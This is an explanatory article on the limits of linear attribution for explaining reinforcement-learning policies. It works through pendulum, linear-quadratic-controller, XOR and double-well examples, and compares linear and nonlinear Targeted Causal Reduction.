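# Why linear attribution fails to explain reinforcement-learning policies: non-monotonic effects and trajectory classes that are not linearly separable

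## What is being explained and what makes an explanation linear

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Such agents play board games at a superhuman level and control robots, and most of them choose their actions with neural networks that have too many parameters for a person to read. Explainable reinforcement learning studies methods that make this behaviour understandable. Many of these methods use attribution, which gives each input variable a number for its contribution to an output. In linear attribution, the simplest kind, each variable has one fixed weight, which is positive if increasing the variable raises the output and negative if increasing it lowers the output.

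Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argued in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* that linear explanations miss effects that change direction, as when a middle value is best, and differences between kinds of behaviour that no weighted sum can tell apart. They compared a linear and a nonlinear version of Targeted Causal Reduction (TCR), a method that condenses the states and actions of a whole episode into one number and uses that number to explain the reward.

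### A pendulum to be swung upright

The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* is a standard simulated environment for testing learning algorithms. A rod hangs from a fixed pivot at a random angle, and the agent applies a turning force, or torque, to swing it upright and keep it there. The torque is too weak to lift the rod in one go, so the agent has to rock it back and forth to build up momentum.

The **state** is a description of the world at one moment, here the angle $\theta$ and the angular velocity $\dot\theta$. The angle is 0 when the rod stands upright and $\pi$ or $-\pi$ when it hangs straight down. The **action** $a$ is the torque, between −2 and 2 newton-metres, with positive values for counterclockwise. A **policy** is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state; it may name one action or give probabilities for several. After every action the environment returns a **reward**,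 a number that grades the moment:

$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,a^2)$$

The highest possible reward is 0, when the rod is upright and motionless with no torque on it, and the lowest is about −16.27. An episode lasts 200 steps. Its **trajectory** is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards, and its **return** is the sum of the rewards, here between −3,255 and 0. OpenAI's primer *Part 1* also describes a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less. Kekić and colleagues use the undiscounted sum.

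### Why this action, and why this return

Someone watching the pendulum can ask why the agent pushed clockwise at step 40, or why some episodes end with a much lower return than others. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) call these two targets of explanation behaviour and outcomes, and use a small example to show that something can influence behaviour without influencing the outcome. A self-driving car follows road signs to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right, and the car turns right, but a left turn would have led to the destination by a route of equal length. The sign therefore influences what the car does but not how far it travels. They add a third target, predictions, which are estimates of an outcome. The car ignores the distances printed on the signs, but an onlooker could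 use them to estimate how much of the journey remains.

A map can be linear for one of these questions and not for the other. Suppose a controller keeps the rod near the top with the torque $a = -k\theta - c\dot\theta$, where $k$ and $c$ are fixed numbers. Its action is a weighted sum of the state variables, so a linear map explains it exactly. But the reward contains $\theta^2$ and is highest at the middle angle, which no single weight on $\theta$ can express. The reverse is true of a thermostat that runs a heater at full power below 18 degrees and switches it off above. No weighted sum reproduces that jump, but if the reward at each step is minus the fuel burned, the return is a weighted sum of the actions.

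Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or one action. Only 13 papers explain sequences. At the action level, the largest group, 54 works, measures how much each feature of a state mattered to the agent's choice. This group includes uses of LIME, which fits a linear model to the policy's output near a single state. At the policy level, 88 works give the policy itself a readable form, most often a decision tree, and 34 of those fit a readable surrogate model to imitate an opaque policy. Kekić and colleagues also class their method as policy-level, following an older scheme by Milani and colleagues that has separate categories for feature importance and the learning process. But a tree that imitates a policy explains which action follows from which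 state, whereas a TCR map explains why returns vary from episode to episode.

### One weight for each variable

Write $x_{j,t}$ for the value of variable $j$ at time step $t$. A linear explanation map of the return is then

$$Z = \sum_{j}\sum_{t} w_{j,t}\,x_{j,t}, \qquad \hat{Y} = \alpha Z + \beta$$

where the $w_{j,t}$ are fixed weights, $\hat{Y}$ is the estimated return, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. For the pendulum, with an angle, a velocity and a torque at each of 200 steps, that comes to about 600 weights. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, introduced the linear version of TCR with a map of this form, which they chose "to maximize interpretability".

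If $\alpha$ is positive, a positive weight on torque at step 10 means that, with everything else equal, more counterclockwise torque at that step goes with a higher estimated return, and one extra unit adds $\alpha w$ to the estimate. The size of a weight, unlike its sign, depends on the variable's units. Measuring the angle in degrees instead of radians shrinks its weight by a factor of about 57 without changing the estimates, so a reader can rank variables by weight only after putting them on a common scale.

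A weight near zero can mean that the variable has no effect or that it has opposite effects that cancel. If every angle from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ is equally likely, the best straight-line fit to $-\theta^2$ is flat, so the angle gets a weight of zero. A reader would conclude that the angle is irrelevant, even though it contributes the largest term in the reward.

The weight on torque at step 10 describes the effect of a harder push with everything else equal. But a harder push changes every later state, so the weight does not measure its full effect. TCR therefore has two maps. The reduction map, tau, has the form above and runs over states and actions. The intervention map, omega, describes what happens to $Z$ when an experimenter disturbs the actions.

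Five more terms recur in the debate, and the pendulum illustrates each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-monotonic effect | An effect that changes direction as the variable grows | As the angle goes from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, the reward rises until the rod is upright and then falls |
| Linearly separable | Said of two classes that one threshold on one weighted sum can tell apart | Rods turning clockwise and rods turning counterclockwise: a threshold of zero on angular velocity divides them |
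| Additive map | A sum of functions of single variables, each of which may be curved | The reward formula: a curve in angle, plus a curve in velocity, plus a curve in torque |
| Interaction | A case where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another | Counterclockwise torque speeds up a rod that is turning counterclockwise and slows one that is turning clockwise |
| Shift intervention | A deliberate small addition to a variable | The policy picks a torque of 0.5, the experimenter adds 0.1, and the environment receives 0.6 |

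Rods moving towards the upright position and rods moving away from it form two classes that are *not* linearly separable. A rod moves towards the top when its angle and velocity have opposite signs, and away when the signs agree. Written as (angle, velocity), the states (1, −1) and (−1, 1) move towards the top, while (1, 1) and (−1, −1) move away. Any weighted sum of angle and velocity totals zero over each pair, so no threshold can have both members of one pair above it and both members of the other below. An additive map with curved functions also gives the two pairs equal totals, because each value of each variable occurs once in each pair, so it cannot separate them either. Only a map with an interaction can separate these classes using the angle and velocity at a single moment.

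Shift interventions matter because they provide evidence about causes rather than only correlations. A shift adds to a variable's value while preserving its dependence on its usual causes. The alternative, setting the variable to a constant, removes that dependence. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve point out that when an experimenter sets many variables this way at once, one intervention can mask the effects of another. In the reinforcement-learning version, Kekić and colleagues add a small random shift to the actions the policy picks and never shift the states directly.

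### Three things called "linear"

The formula above is linear in the raw variables, meaning each variable enters untransformed and its effect has the same slope everywhere. "Linear" also has two other common senses in this literature, neither of which implies linearity in the raw variables.

A linear explanation is a weighted sum of chosen features. The Farama Foundation's pendulum environment gives the agent $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, the coordinates of the rod's free end, rather than the angle $\theta$. As $\cos\theta$ grows from −1 to 1, the rod gets steadily closer to upright and the angle's part of the reward steadily improves. A single positive weight on $\cos\theta$ can therefore express that upright is best, which a single weight on $\theta$ cannot. So whether an effect is non-monotonic depends on the variable used to describe it. In their pendulum experiments, Kekić and colleagues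 replaced the two coordinates with $\theta$, which they considered more natural. This makes the maps easier to read, but it also makes the linear method's task harder than it would be with the agent's own inputs.

Their nonlinear method, nTCR, also uses chosen features. It passes the value of each variable at each time step through bell-shaped curves centred on different values and takes a weighted sum of the results. This sum is linear in the features but nonlinear in the raw variables. Because it is additive, it cannot represent interactions between variables at a single time step. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies*, their slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2026) describe this class of functions as a "middle ground" between linear maps and full nonlinearity.

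The remaining use of the word belongs to an axiom. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, satisfy a condition called linearity:

$$\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta v) = \alpha\,\phi_i(u) + \beta\,\phi_i(v)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are two games, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are any two numbers, and $\phi_i$ is the credit that goes to player $i$. Beechey and colleagues apply the condition to policies. Suppose a road sign's direction contributes 0.5 to the probability of a right turn under one policy and 0.25 under another. If an agent tosses a fair coin at each step to decide which policy to follow, the sign's contribution must be 0.375. The axiom restricts how credits combine when functions combine, but not how a credit changes with the variable. With the angle as the only player, $-\theta^2$ as the result and every angle equally likely, the Shapley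 value is the result minus its average, $-\theta^2 + \pi^2/3$. This credit peaks at about 3.3 when the rod is upright and falls on either side to about −6.6 when it hangs down, yet it satisfies the linearity axiom.

### The claim

In an appendix to their July 2025 paper, presented at ICLR in April 2026, Kekić and colleagues apply linear TCR to the same pendulum policies as nTCR. They conclude from the comparison that linear TCR misses any effect of a state on the expected reward that changes direction, such as a U-shaped one. They also conclude that it fails to distinguish qualitatively different classes of trajectory, such as clockwise and counterclockwise swings, "that are not linearly separable". They present both as fundamental limits of the linear method, and their reasons would apply to any linear explanation map.

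Raising $x_{j,t}$ by one unit changes $\hat{Y}$ by $\alpha w_{j,t}$ whatever the starting value, so the linear model cannot represent a U-shaped effect. The model is more restricted than the paper's phrase "can only capture monotonic relationships" implies. An effect that always rises but levels off is monotonic, yet a linear map captures only its direction. These limits apply to the variables that enter the sum, and a different choice of variables can remove the problem, as $\cos\theta$ does.

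The conclusion about trajectory classes is true by definition if the classes are not linearly separable, but that condition is easier to assume than to establish. Fitting a linear TCR map finds weights that account for changes in the return, which may not be weights that sort trajectories into groups. The fitted weights can therefore fail to show two groups that another weighted sum would separate cleanly, so this failure does not prove that the groups are linearly inseparable. The algebra also does not establish how often the returns of trained policies have these shapes or how badly the weights mislead a reader when they do, which are both empirical questions.

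## A linear controller whose return is U-shaped

A system small enough to solve by hand shows how wrong a linear explanation can be. A controller moves an object at position $x$ on a line toward a target at zero. At each step it adds a push $u$, so the next position is $x' = x + u$. The policy is $u = -0.5x$, which halves the distance to the target at each step. The cost per step is $x^2 + u^2$, where the first term penalizes distance from the target and the second penalizes pushing.

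This is a small case of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) restates the textbook result that every problem of this kind has an optimal policy that is linear in the state, so a linear policy is a natural choice here. The best one is roughly $u = -0.618x$. Using −0.5 as the coefficient raises the cost by about 3% but keeps the arithmetic simple.

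### From the policy to the return

The position halves at every step, from $x_0$ to $x_0/2$ to $x_0/4$ and so on. Since $u^2 = 0.25x^2$, each step costs $1.25x^2$, and the cost falls to a quarter of its previous value each time. The return $G$ is minus the total cost:

$$G = -1.25\,x_0^2\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots\right) = -1.25 \cdot \tfrac43\,x_0^2 = -\tfrac53\,x_0^2$$

The sum runs forever, but everything after the tenth step adds only about a millionth of the total.

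Fazel and colleagues, in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018), use a formula that gives the same answer without the series. For a policy $u = -Kx$ the total cost is $x_0^\top P x_0$, where $P$ solves

$$P = Q + K^\top R K + (A - BK)^\top P (A - BK)$$

$A$ and $B$ describe how the state and the action determine the next state, and $Q$ and $R$ weight the state and the action in the cost. In this example all four equal 1 and $K$ is 0.5, so $P = 1 + 0.25 + 0.25P$ and $P = 5/3$. The formula also applies to states with many variables. The return of any linear policy that keeps the total cost finite is quadratic in the starting state, whether or not the policy is good.

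A linear map, here with a slope of −0.5, fits the action exactly, as it did for the controller that kept the pendulum near the top. But the return is an upside-down U that is highest for a start at zero and falls equally on both sides.

### Fitting a line to the return

Suppose an analyst records many episodes with starts spread evenly between −1 and 1, and fits a straight line to the returns by least squares. The slope of that line is

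$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x_0, G)}{\operatorname{var}(x_0)} = -\frac53 \cdot \frac{E[x_0^3]}{\operatorname{var}(x_0)} = 0$$

because the cubes of the positive starts cancel those of the negative ones. The line is flat at the average return of −5/9, although the true return ranges from 0 to −5/3. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that the fitted line accounts for, is also zero. Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that $R^2$ equals the highest squared correlation that any weighted sum of the inputs can reach, so no other weights would do better.

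Adding more variables would not help either. In this system, the position at step $t$ is $x_0/2^t$ and the push is $-x_0/2^{t+1}$. Both are fixed multiples of $x_0$, so any weighted sum over the whole trajectory is also a fixed multiple of $x_0$.

This happens because $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated whenever the distribution of $x$ is symmetric about zero, even though $x$ determines $x^2$. The pendulum's angle got a weight of zero for the same reason. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) describes the least-squares slope as a weighted average of the slopes of the lines through every pair of data points, with more weight on pairs that are further apart horizontally. For the controller, the line through the starts $a$ and $b$ has slope $-\tfrac53(a+b)$. The starts 0.2 and 0.8 give −5/3 and their mirror images −0.2 and −0.8 give +5/3, so the strong, consistent trends on the two sides cancel in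 the average.

The zero depends on where the episodes start. For starts spread evenly over an interval with midpoint $c$, the slope is $-\tfrac{10}{3}c$.

| Starts | Fitted slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | −5/3 | 0.79 |
| 0 to 2 | −10/3 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | −10/3 | 0.999 |
| −2 to 0 | +10/3 | 0.94 |

If two analysts tested the same controller, one using starts on the right and the other using starts on the left, one would report that starting further to the right lowers the return and the other that it raises it. Both would get an excellent fit and be correct about the starts they sampled. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) proves the general rule that, among data sets that share the same average response to the inputs, the fitted slopes depend on which inputs the data contain if and only if that response is nonlinear.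 The line fitted to the controller's action has a slope of −0.5 on every interval, as the rule predicts for a linear response. An analyst can check any linear explanation in the same way, by refitting it to different parts of the data.

A high $R^2$ does not show that the relationship is linear. Buja and colleagues point out that almost any curve looks straight over a narrow range. With starts only between 0.9 and 1.1, the U would not be visible. Even when fitted on 0 to 2, the line gives a return of +10/9 at zero, although no return can be positive. The line falls by 3.3 for each unit further right, but the actual return falls by 1.7 over the first unit and 5 over the second.

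This matters more in reinforcement learning than in a survey or a laboratory because the policy helps determine which states appear in the data. Retraining an agent can change the attribution weights, and even their signs, while the reward function stays the same. Kekić and colleagues acknowledge this averaging in linear TCR, whose weights give a variable's contribution across all the states and actions in the data.

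### Shifting the first action

Experiments can reveal causes that observation misses, so shift interventions might seem to offer a way out. Suppose an experimenter adds $d$ to the first push and leaves the rest to the policy. The first push becomes $-0.5x_0 + d$ and the next position $0.5x_0 + d$. From there the policy's remaining cost is 5/3 times the square of that position, so

$$G = -x_0^2 - (-0.5x_0 + d)^2 - \tfrac53(0.5x_0 + d)^2 = -\tfrac53x_0^2 - \tfrac23x_0d - \tfrac83d^2$$

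When the starts are symmetric about zero, the middle term averages out and the shift changes the mean return by $-\tfrac83d^2$. This change is the same for $d$ and $-d$, so a shift of 0.3 in either direction lowers the mean return by 0.24. If the experimenter shifts equally often in both directions, a line fitted to the results is flat again, although every shift lowers the mean return.

A linear map also fails to explain the return when all the actions are shifted at once. If the start and every shift change sign, every position and push in the episode changes sign too, but the cost, a sum of squares, stays the same. Each episode therefore has a mirror image with the same return and opposite values of every variable. If both are equally likely, every variable has zero covariance with the return, and the best linear map has zero slope. This result requires only the mirror symmetry, so the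 cost need not be a sum of squares. The pendulum's physics and reward have the same symmetry, although a policy trained on the pendulum may not.

The middle term, $-\tfrac23x_0d$, shows that the controller is too gentle, which is the most useful finding in the experiment. For a given start, the best shift is $d = -x_0/8$, which turns the first push into $-0.625x_0$ and raises the return by $x_0^2/24$. This correction points left for starts on the right and right for starts on the left, so it cancels in any average over both sides. A curved function of $d$ alone would correctly show that shifts hurt on average but would miss this fault, because the effect of a shift depends on the start. If all starts were between 0 and 2, a linear map would find half of the correction, a small push to the left.

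### Classes on the two sides of a threshold

An explanation may also have to distinguish between classes of trajectories. A weighted sum with a threshold divides the space of possible trajectories into two half-spaces separated by a flat boundary. A half-space contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so it contains every weighted average of its points. The set of all weighted averages of the trajectories in a class is the class's **convex hull**. For dots on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.

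Two classes are linearly separable only if their convex hulls do not overlap. If the hulls shared a point, a threshold that separated the classes would have to have that point on both sides. For finite numbers of trajectories, the converse also holds, so some weighted sum separates the classes whenever their hulls do not overlap. Finding one point in both hulls therefore proves that the classes are not linearly separable, which a failed attempt to fit a linear map cannot prove.

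One class of trajectories stays within ±1 of the target throughout, and the other leaves this band on either side. The step-by-step average of a trajectory that drifts out to the right and its mirror image on the left stays at the target, so it belongs to the first class. The convex hulls of the two classes therefore overlap, and no weighted sum of the positions can separate them. The classes follow the same U-shape as the return, with both extremes in one class and the middle values in the other.

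A curved additive map solves the problem. It assigns each step the amount by which the distance from the target exceeds 1, or zero if the distance is at most 1, and adds these amounts up. The total is zero for every trajectory that stays in the band and positive for every trajectory that leaves it.

A linear score can be fairly accurate even when the classes are not linearly separable. Suppose an episode's class depends only on its final position, and final positions are spread evenly between −2 and 2. An analyst who labels everything above 1 as "left the band" classifies 75% of the episodes correctly. The errors are the episodes that end below −1, which are all labeled as having stayed. An analyst who saw only the accuracy figure would not know that the explanation omits one of the two ways to fail.

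### When two variables have to agree

Fitting a separate curve to each feature is not always enough. Suppose a ball reaches a player on the left or the right and spins to the left or the right, and the return is 1 when side and spin agree and 0 when they differ. This is exclusive or (XOR) with the labels swapped. An additive map gives each case a score $f(\text{side}) + g(\text{spin})$. As with the rods moving towards and away from the top, the scores of the two agreeing cases and those of the two disagreeing cases have the same total, $f(L) + f(R) + g(L) + g(R)$, whatever the functions. But the true returns total 2 for the agreeing cases and 0 for the disagreeing ones. If the four cases are equally common, the best additive map estimates 0.5 for each of them and has an $R^2$ of zero.

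Tsang and colleagues explain in *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) why curvature makes no difference here. A straight line passes through any two points, so when each variable has only two values, every additive map is already a linear one. They detect interactions with a mixed difference over the four cases:

$$F(R,R) - F(R,L) - F(L,R) + F(L,L)$$

This is zero for every additive function $F$, but for the ball it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$. An additive map would still fail if we allowed intermediate positions and spins, because it would still have to give the right values in these four cases.

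A return that depends only on whether two variables agree is an extreme case. Most interactions also include effects of the single variables, which an additive map can capture. Lengerich and colleagues show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) that AND and OR both consist of XOR plus such effects. If the return were 1 only for balls that arrive on the right *and* spin to the right, and the four combinations of side and spin were equally common, an additive map would account for two thirds of the variance.

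A return that depends only on whether side and spin agree can still look additive when the data are lopsided. Suppose nine balls in ten arrive on the right, whatever their spin, and the two spins are equally common. Then 90% of the balls that spin to the right get a return of 1, against 10% of the others, and an additive map reaches an $R^2$ of 0.64 by predicting a higher return for rightward spin. For the one ball in ten that arrives on the left, rightward spin actually lowers the return. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) shows that the product of two variables is a pure interaction only if the variables are uncorrelated and both average zero. As with the U-shape, moving the data away from the centre makes a simple map fit better, which hides the effect it misses.

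The four-case proof applies to a map of side and spin alone. A trajectory also contains later states, and one of these may record how the two variables combined. If a rod has angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $v$, and its angle a short time $h$ later is $\theta' = \theta + hv$, then

$$\theta'^2 - \theta^2 - h^2v^2 = 2h\theta v$$

The left side is a sum of functions that each take one variable. The right side is positive for rods moving away from the top and negative for rods moving towards it. An additive map that includes the next angle can therefore separate these two classes, but one limited to a single moment cannot. The controller's return is a sum of squares of positions and pushes, so an additive map over the whole trajectory reproduces it exactly, even under shifts. Additive maps fail when the reward depends on a combination that no single recorded variable reflects.

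### Choosing better variables

A defender of linear maps can reply that better variables would fix these failures, as $\cos\theta$ does for the pendulum's angle. If the analyst uses $x_0^2$ instead of $x_0$, one weight of −5/3 explains the controller's return exactly, for any range of starts. The distance $|x_0|$ works nearly as well. For starts between −1 and 1, its weight is also −5/3, with an $R^2$ of 0.94, and a reader would correctly conclude that being further from the target is worse. For the ball, the analyst can code left as −1 and right as 1 and add the product of side and spin as a third variable. This product is 1 when side and spin agree and −1 when they differ, so a single weight on it is enough.

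The reply is correct, but it presupposes that the analyst knows where the effect turns. Move the controller's target from 0 to 1, with starts between 0 and 2, and $x_0^2$ alone has an $R^2$ of only 0.06. Including both $x_0$ and $x_0^2$ avoids having to know the turning point, because

$$-\tfrac53(x_0 - 1)^2 = -\tfrac53 + \tfrac{10}{3}x_0 - \tfrac53x_0^2$$

and least squares will find these weights. But the weight of 10/3 on $x_0$ no longer means that a start further to the right is better, since nobody can change $x_0$ while holding $x_0^2$ fixed. To read the explanation, one has to combine the two terms and look at the curve. At that point the map is really a curved additive map, and the simple reading of one weight per variable has gone.

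Including interactions requires even more knowledge. A pendulum episode has about 600 variables, so squares add only 600 features, but there are 179,700 possible pairs and nearly 36 million triples. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) classifies additive models by the largest number of variables that may interact in one term. Order 1 allows no interactions, order 2 allows pairs, and a model with no limit can represent any function. According to the paper, researchers often consider models up to order 3 interpretable. But once interactions are allowed, the same function can be decomposed in many ways, so an analyst needs another rule to divide credit between the individual variables and their interactions.

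Designers of learning agents face a similar problem. Poole and Mackworth write in the textbook chapter *Learning to Act* that an agent whose estimates are linear in features needs extra knowledge of the domain, and that finding adequate features is often difficult. Explanation adds a further difficulty because its purpose is to discover what matters to the return. An analyst who already knows that the return depends on the distance from the target, not on which side of it the system is, has much of the explanation before fitting anything. The bell-shaped curves in nTCR reduce the need for prior knowledge about single variables, though not about interactions, because they can locate a turning point that the analyst has not specified.

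The data can also reveal missing features. Ding's textbook recommends plotting the residuals, the differences between actual and fitted outcomes, against each input. For the controller with starts between −1 and 1, this plot would show the upside-down U, and the analyst could add the squared term. For the ball, the plot would show no pattern in the average residual, which is zero for each side and each spin because one case lies 0.5 above the fitted value and one lies 0.5 below. The pattern appears only when the analyst looks at side and spin together, and in a long trajectory the analyst would have to know or search for the right pair.

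## A ball between two wells, where a linear map separates the outcomes

A linear map can separate the outcomes of a strongly nonlinear system, even though no linear map could explain the return of the linear controller in the previous section. Kekić and colleagues give an example in their paper on linear TCR, presented at the 2024 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They designed the method for scientific simulations, so their examples have no agent or reward. The target is any number that a researcher can compute from a run, such as the speed of a group of weights or where a ball comes to rest.

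### From a simulation to two variables

Linear TCR treats the simulation as a **structural causal model**, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and some random noise. Many simulations that advance in time steps already have this form. If $F(x)$ is the rate at which $x$ changes, a simple simulation computes

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\,F(x_k) + U_{k+1}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $U$ is noise. A shift intervention adds one more term, $i_{k+1}$, to the right-hand side. The researcher does not have to know which variables influence which, but must be able to run the simulation and shift its variables.

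The method then learns a much smaller model with one cause $Z$ and the target $Y$:

$$Z = \tau \cdot X, \qquad \text{shift in } Z = \omega \cdot i, \qquad Y = \alpha Z + \beta + \text{noise}$$

Here $X$ lists the simulation's variables, except those that define the target $Y$, and $i$ lists the shifts. The researcher chooses $Y$ in advance, and the method learns everything else. Omega, like tau, is linear, with one weight for each shift. In the small model, $Z$ and the noise are both Gaussian, and a shift moves the mean of $Z$ without changing its spread. No shift may act on $Y$ directly, so the model has to account for every change in $Y$ through $Z$.

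### The consistency loss

There are two ways to find out what a set of shifts does. One is to apply the shifts in the full simulation, run it, and compute $Z$ and $Y$ from the result. The other is to convert the shifts with omega, move $Z$ by that amount in the small model, and see what happens to $Y$. If the small model is a good one, both give the same distribution of $Z$ and $Y$. The consistency loss measures how far apart they are:

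$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\hat P^{(i)}(Y,Z)\,\|\,P^{(\omega(i))}(Y,Z)\right)\right]$$

$\hat P^{(i)}$ is the distribution from the full simulation, and $P^{(\omega(i))}$ is the one from the small model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. $\mathbb{E}_i$ is an average over many sets of shifts. The researcher decides how often each kind of shift occurs, and more frequent kinds have more influence on the explanation.

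Kekić and colleagues prove that the loss is the sum of two parts. The first is large if $Z$ responds to shifts differently from what omega predicts, and the second is large if the relationship between $Z$ and $Y$ in the shifted simulation differs from the small model's fixed link. They also prove that the loss is never smaller than the mismatch in $Y$ alone, so a map with a low loss must reproduce the effects of shifts on $Y$.

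The divergence between arbitrary distributions is hard to estimate from samples, so the algorithm treats all of them as Gaussian. It then needs only means, variances and covariances. For one set of shifts, the part of the loss that concerns $Z$ becomes

$$\frac12\left[\frac{(\mu_Z + \omega\cdot i - \hat\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_Z^2} + \frac{\hat\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_Z^2} - \ln\frac{\hat\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_Z^2} - 1\right]$$

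where $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of $Z$ in the shifted runs, and $\mu_Z$ and $\sigma_Z^2$ are those of the small model without shifts. The first term is zero if omega predicts the new mean exactly. The others cancel if the shifts leave the variance at $\sigma_Z^2$. In their later paper, Kekić and colleagues note the cost of this shortcut: a low value no longer guarantees that the full distributions match, because two distributions can share a mean and a variance and still have different shapes.

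Each training step in the ball experiment uses a batch of 64 sets of shifts, with 128 runs for each set. The algorithm computes $Z$ for every run with the current tau, estimates the means and variances for each set of shifts, and evaluates the loss. It then updates tau, omega and the link by ordinary gradient descent.

### Why tau and omega differ

A chain of four variables, $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to X_4$, shows the difference between the two maps. Each variable equals the one before it plus noise, and the target is $X_4$. An experimenter may shift any of the first three. The solution is

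$$\tau = (0, 0, 1), \qquad \omega = (1, 1, 1)$$

Tau gives all its weight to $X_3$, the only direct cause of the target $X_4$, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ add no information about $X_4$ once $X_3$ is known. But a one-unit shift in any of the three variables raises $X_3$ by one unit, either directly or through the chain, so omega weights all three shifts equally. Someone who read only tau would conclude that intervening on $X_1$ is pointless, although it works as well as intervening on $X_3$.

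If each variable were instead half the previous one plus noise, tau would be $(0, 0, 0.5)$ and omega $(0.125, 0.25, 0.5)$, because a shift loses half its size at every link. In general, if the target is a single variable, tau contains the direct effects on it, and omega adds the indirect ones:

$$\omega = \tau + A^\top\tau + (A^\top)^2\tau + \dots$$

The matrix $A$ holds the effects that the other variables have on each other. The second term covers paths to the target with one variable in between, the third covers paths with two, and so on. In the original chain, the first three terms are $(0,0,1)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$, and they add up to $(1,1,1)$.

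### When there is only one answer

An explanation is of little use if a very different one fits equally well. Kekić and colleagues prove that linear TCR has a single solution with zero loss if the simulation meets three conditions. Every variable must be a weighted sum of its causes plus independent Gaussian noise. The variables that define the target must not influence the candidate causes. The experimenter must shift every candidate cause, varying the shifts enough to test every combination of causes. The solution is unique except for scale, since doubling tau and omega and halving $\alpha$ changes nothing. On randomly generated linear systems that met these conditions, the algorithm converged to the solution the formula predicts.

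The condition on shifts matters in practice. If the experimenter shifts only $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the chain, both $Z = X_2$ and $Z = X_3$ give zero loss, because every shift passes through both. The data and the loss don't determine which to choose. $X_3$ predicts the target better because it is one step closer, but Kekić and colleagues prefer $X_2$ as a causal explanation because the experimenter intervened on it.

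### The ball and the hump

The double-well experiment takes linear TCR outside the conditions of this theorem. A ball rolls in a landscape of height $V(x) = x^4 - 4x^2$, which has two valleys, or wells, at $x \approx -1.41$ and $x \approx 1.41$ and a hump between them at $x = 0$. Its motion follows

$$m\ddot x + k\dot x + 4x^3 - 8x = 0$$

where $m$ is the mass and $k$ the strength of the friction. The cubic term makes the system nonlinear. Because of friction, the ball eventually settles in one of the wells, and the target $Y$ is positive for the right well and negative for the left.

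The ball starts at $x \approx -2.07$, on the outer slope of the left well, with a velocity of 11 to the right. Kekić and colleagues chose this start so that the ball could end in either well even without interventions. The starting position varies by at most $\pm 5 \times 10^{-7}$. The simulation records position and velocity at 101 moments between time 0 and time 10, which gives 202 variables. At each step it adds noise drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.2)$ and a shift drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.5)$ to the velocity. The shift acts like a small push and is never applied to the position. Friction is strong enough that the ball either stays in the left well or crosses the hump once and stays in the right one.

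The learned link is $Y \approx 1.37Z + 0.45$, so the predicted $Y$ changes sign at $Z = -0.45/1.37 \approx -0.33$. The model predicts the right well when the weighted sum $Z$ is above this threshold and the left well when it is below. More speed to the right raises $Z$, while a position further to the left just before the hump lowers it. Both maps emphasize the period in which the ball either crosses the hump or fails to, and Kekić and colleagues conclude that the method has found the main drivers of the outcome.

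They support this with a plot of position against velocity for the first 20 time points. The runs that the model assigns to the right well are those with enough rightward momentum to clear the hump, which is good evidence that the boundary is in a physically sensible place. But the colours in the plot show the model's predictions, not where the balls ended up, and the paper gives no accuracy figure, so readers can't tell how many balls the model misclassifies.

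The predicted value of $Y$ is also less trustworthy than its sign. If half the balls end at −1.41 and half at 1.41, the final positions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. The Gaussian with that mean and variance peaks at 0, on top of the hump, where a ball almost never comes to rest. The algorithm's loss is the same for both distributions. Because the link is a straight line, a run with $Z = 2$ has a predicted $Y$ of about 3.2, far up the outer slope of the right well.

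### Why one weighted sum is enough

Even without an accuracy figure, we know that some weighted sum separates the two classes, because the ball has settled on one side or the other by the end of each run. A weight of 1 on a late position and 0 on everything else, with a threshold of zero, sorts the runs correctly. The convex hulls of the two classes therefore cannot overlap.

But this weighted sum explains nothing, since it amounts to saying that the ball ended up on the right because it was on the right a moment earlier. Kekić and colleagues stress that TCR emphasized the variables that most influence the target when shifted, and did not concentrate on these late variables, even though they predict the outcome best. The uniqueness theorem does not guarantee this result, since the system is nonlinear and the positions receive no shifts. In the four-variable chain, tau even put its weight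 on the variable nearest the target.

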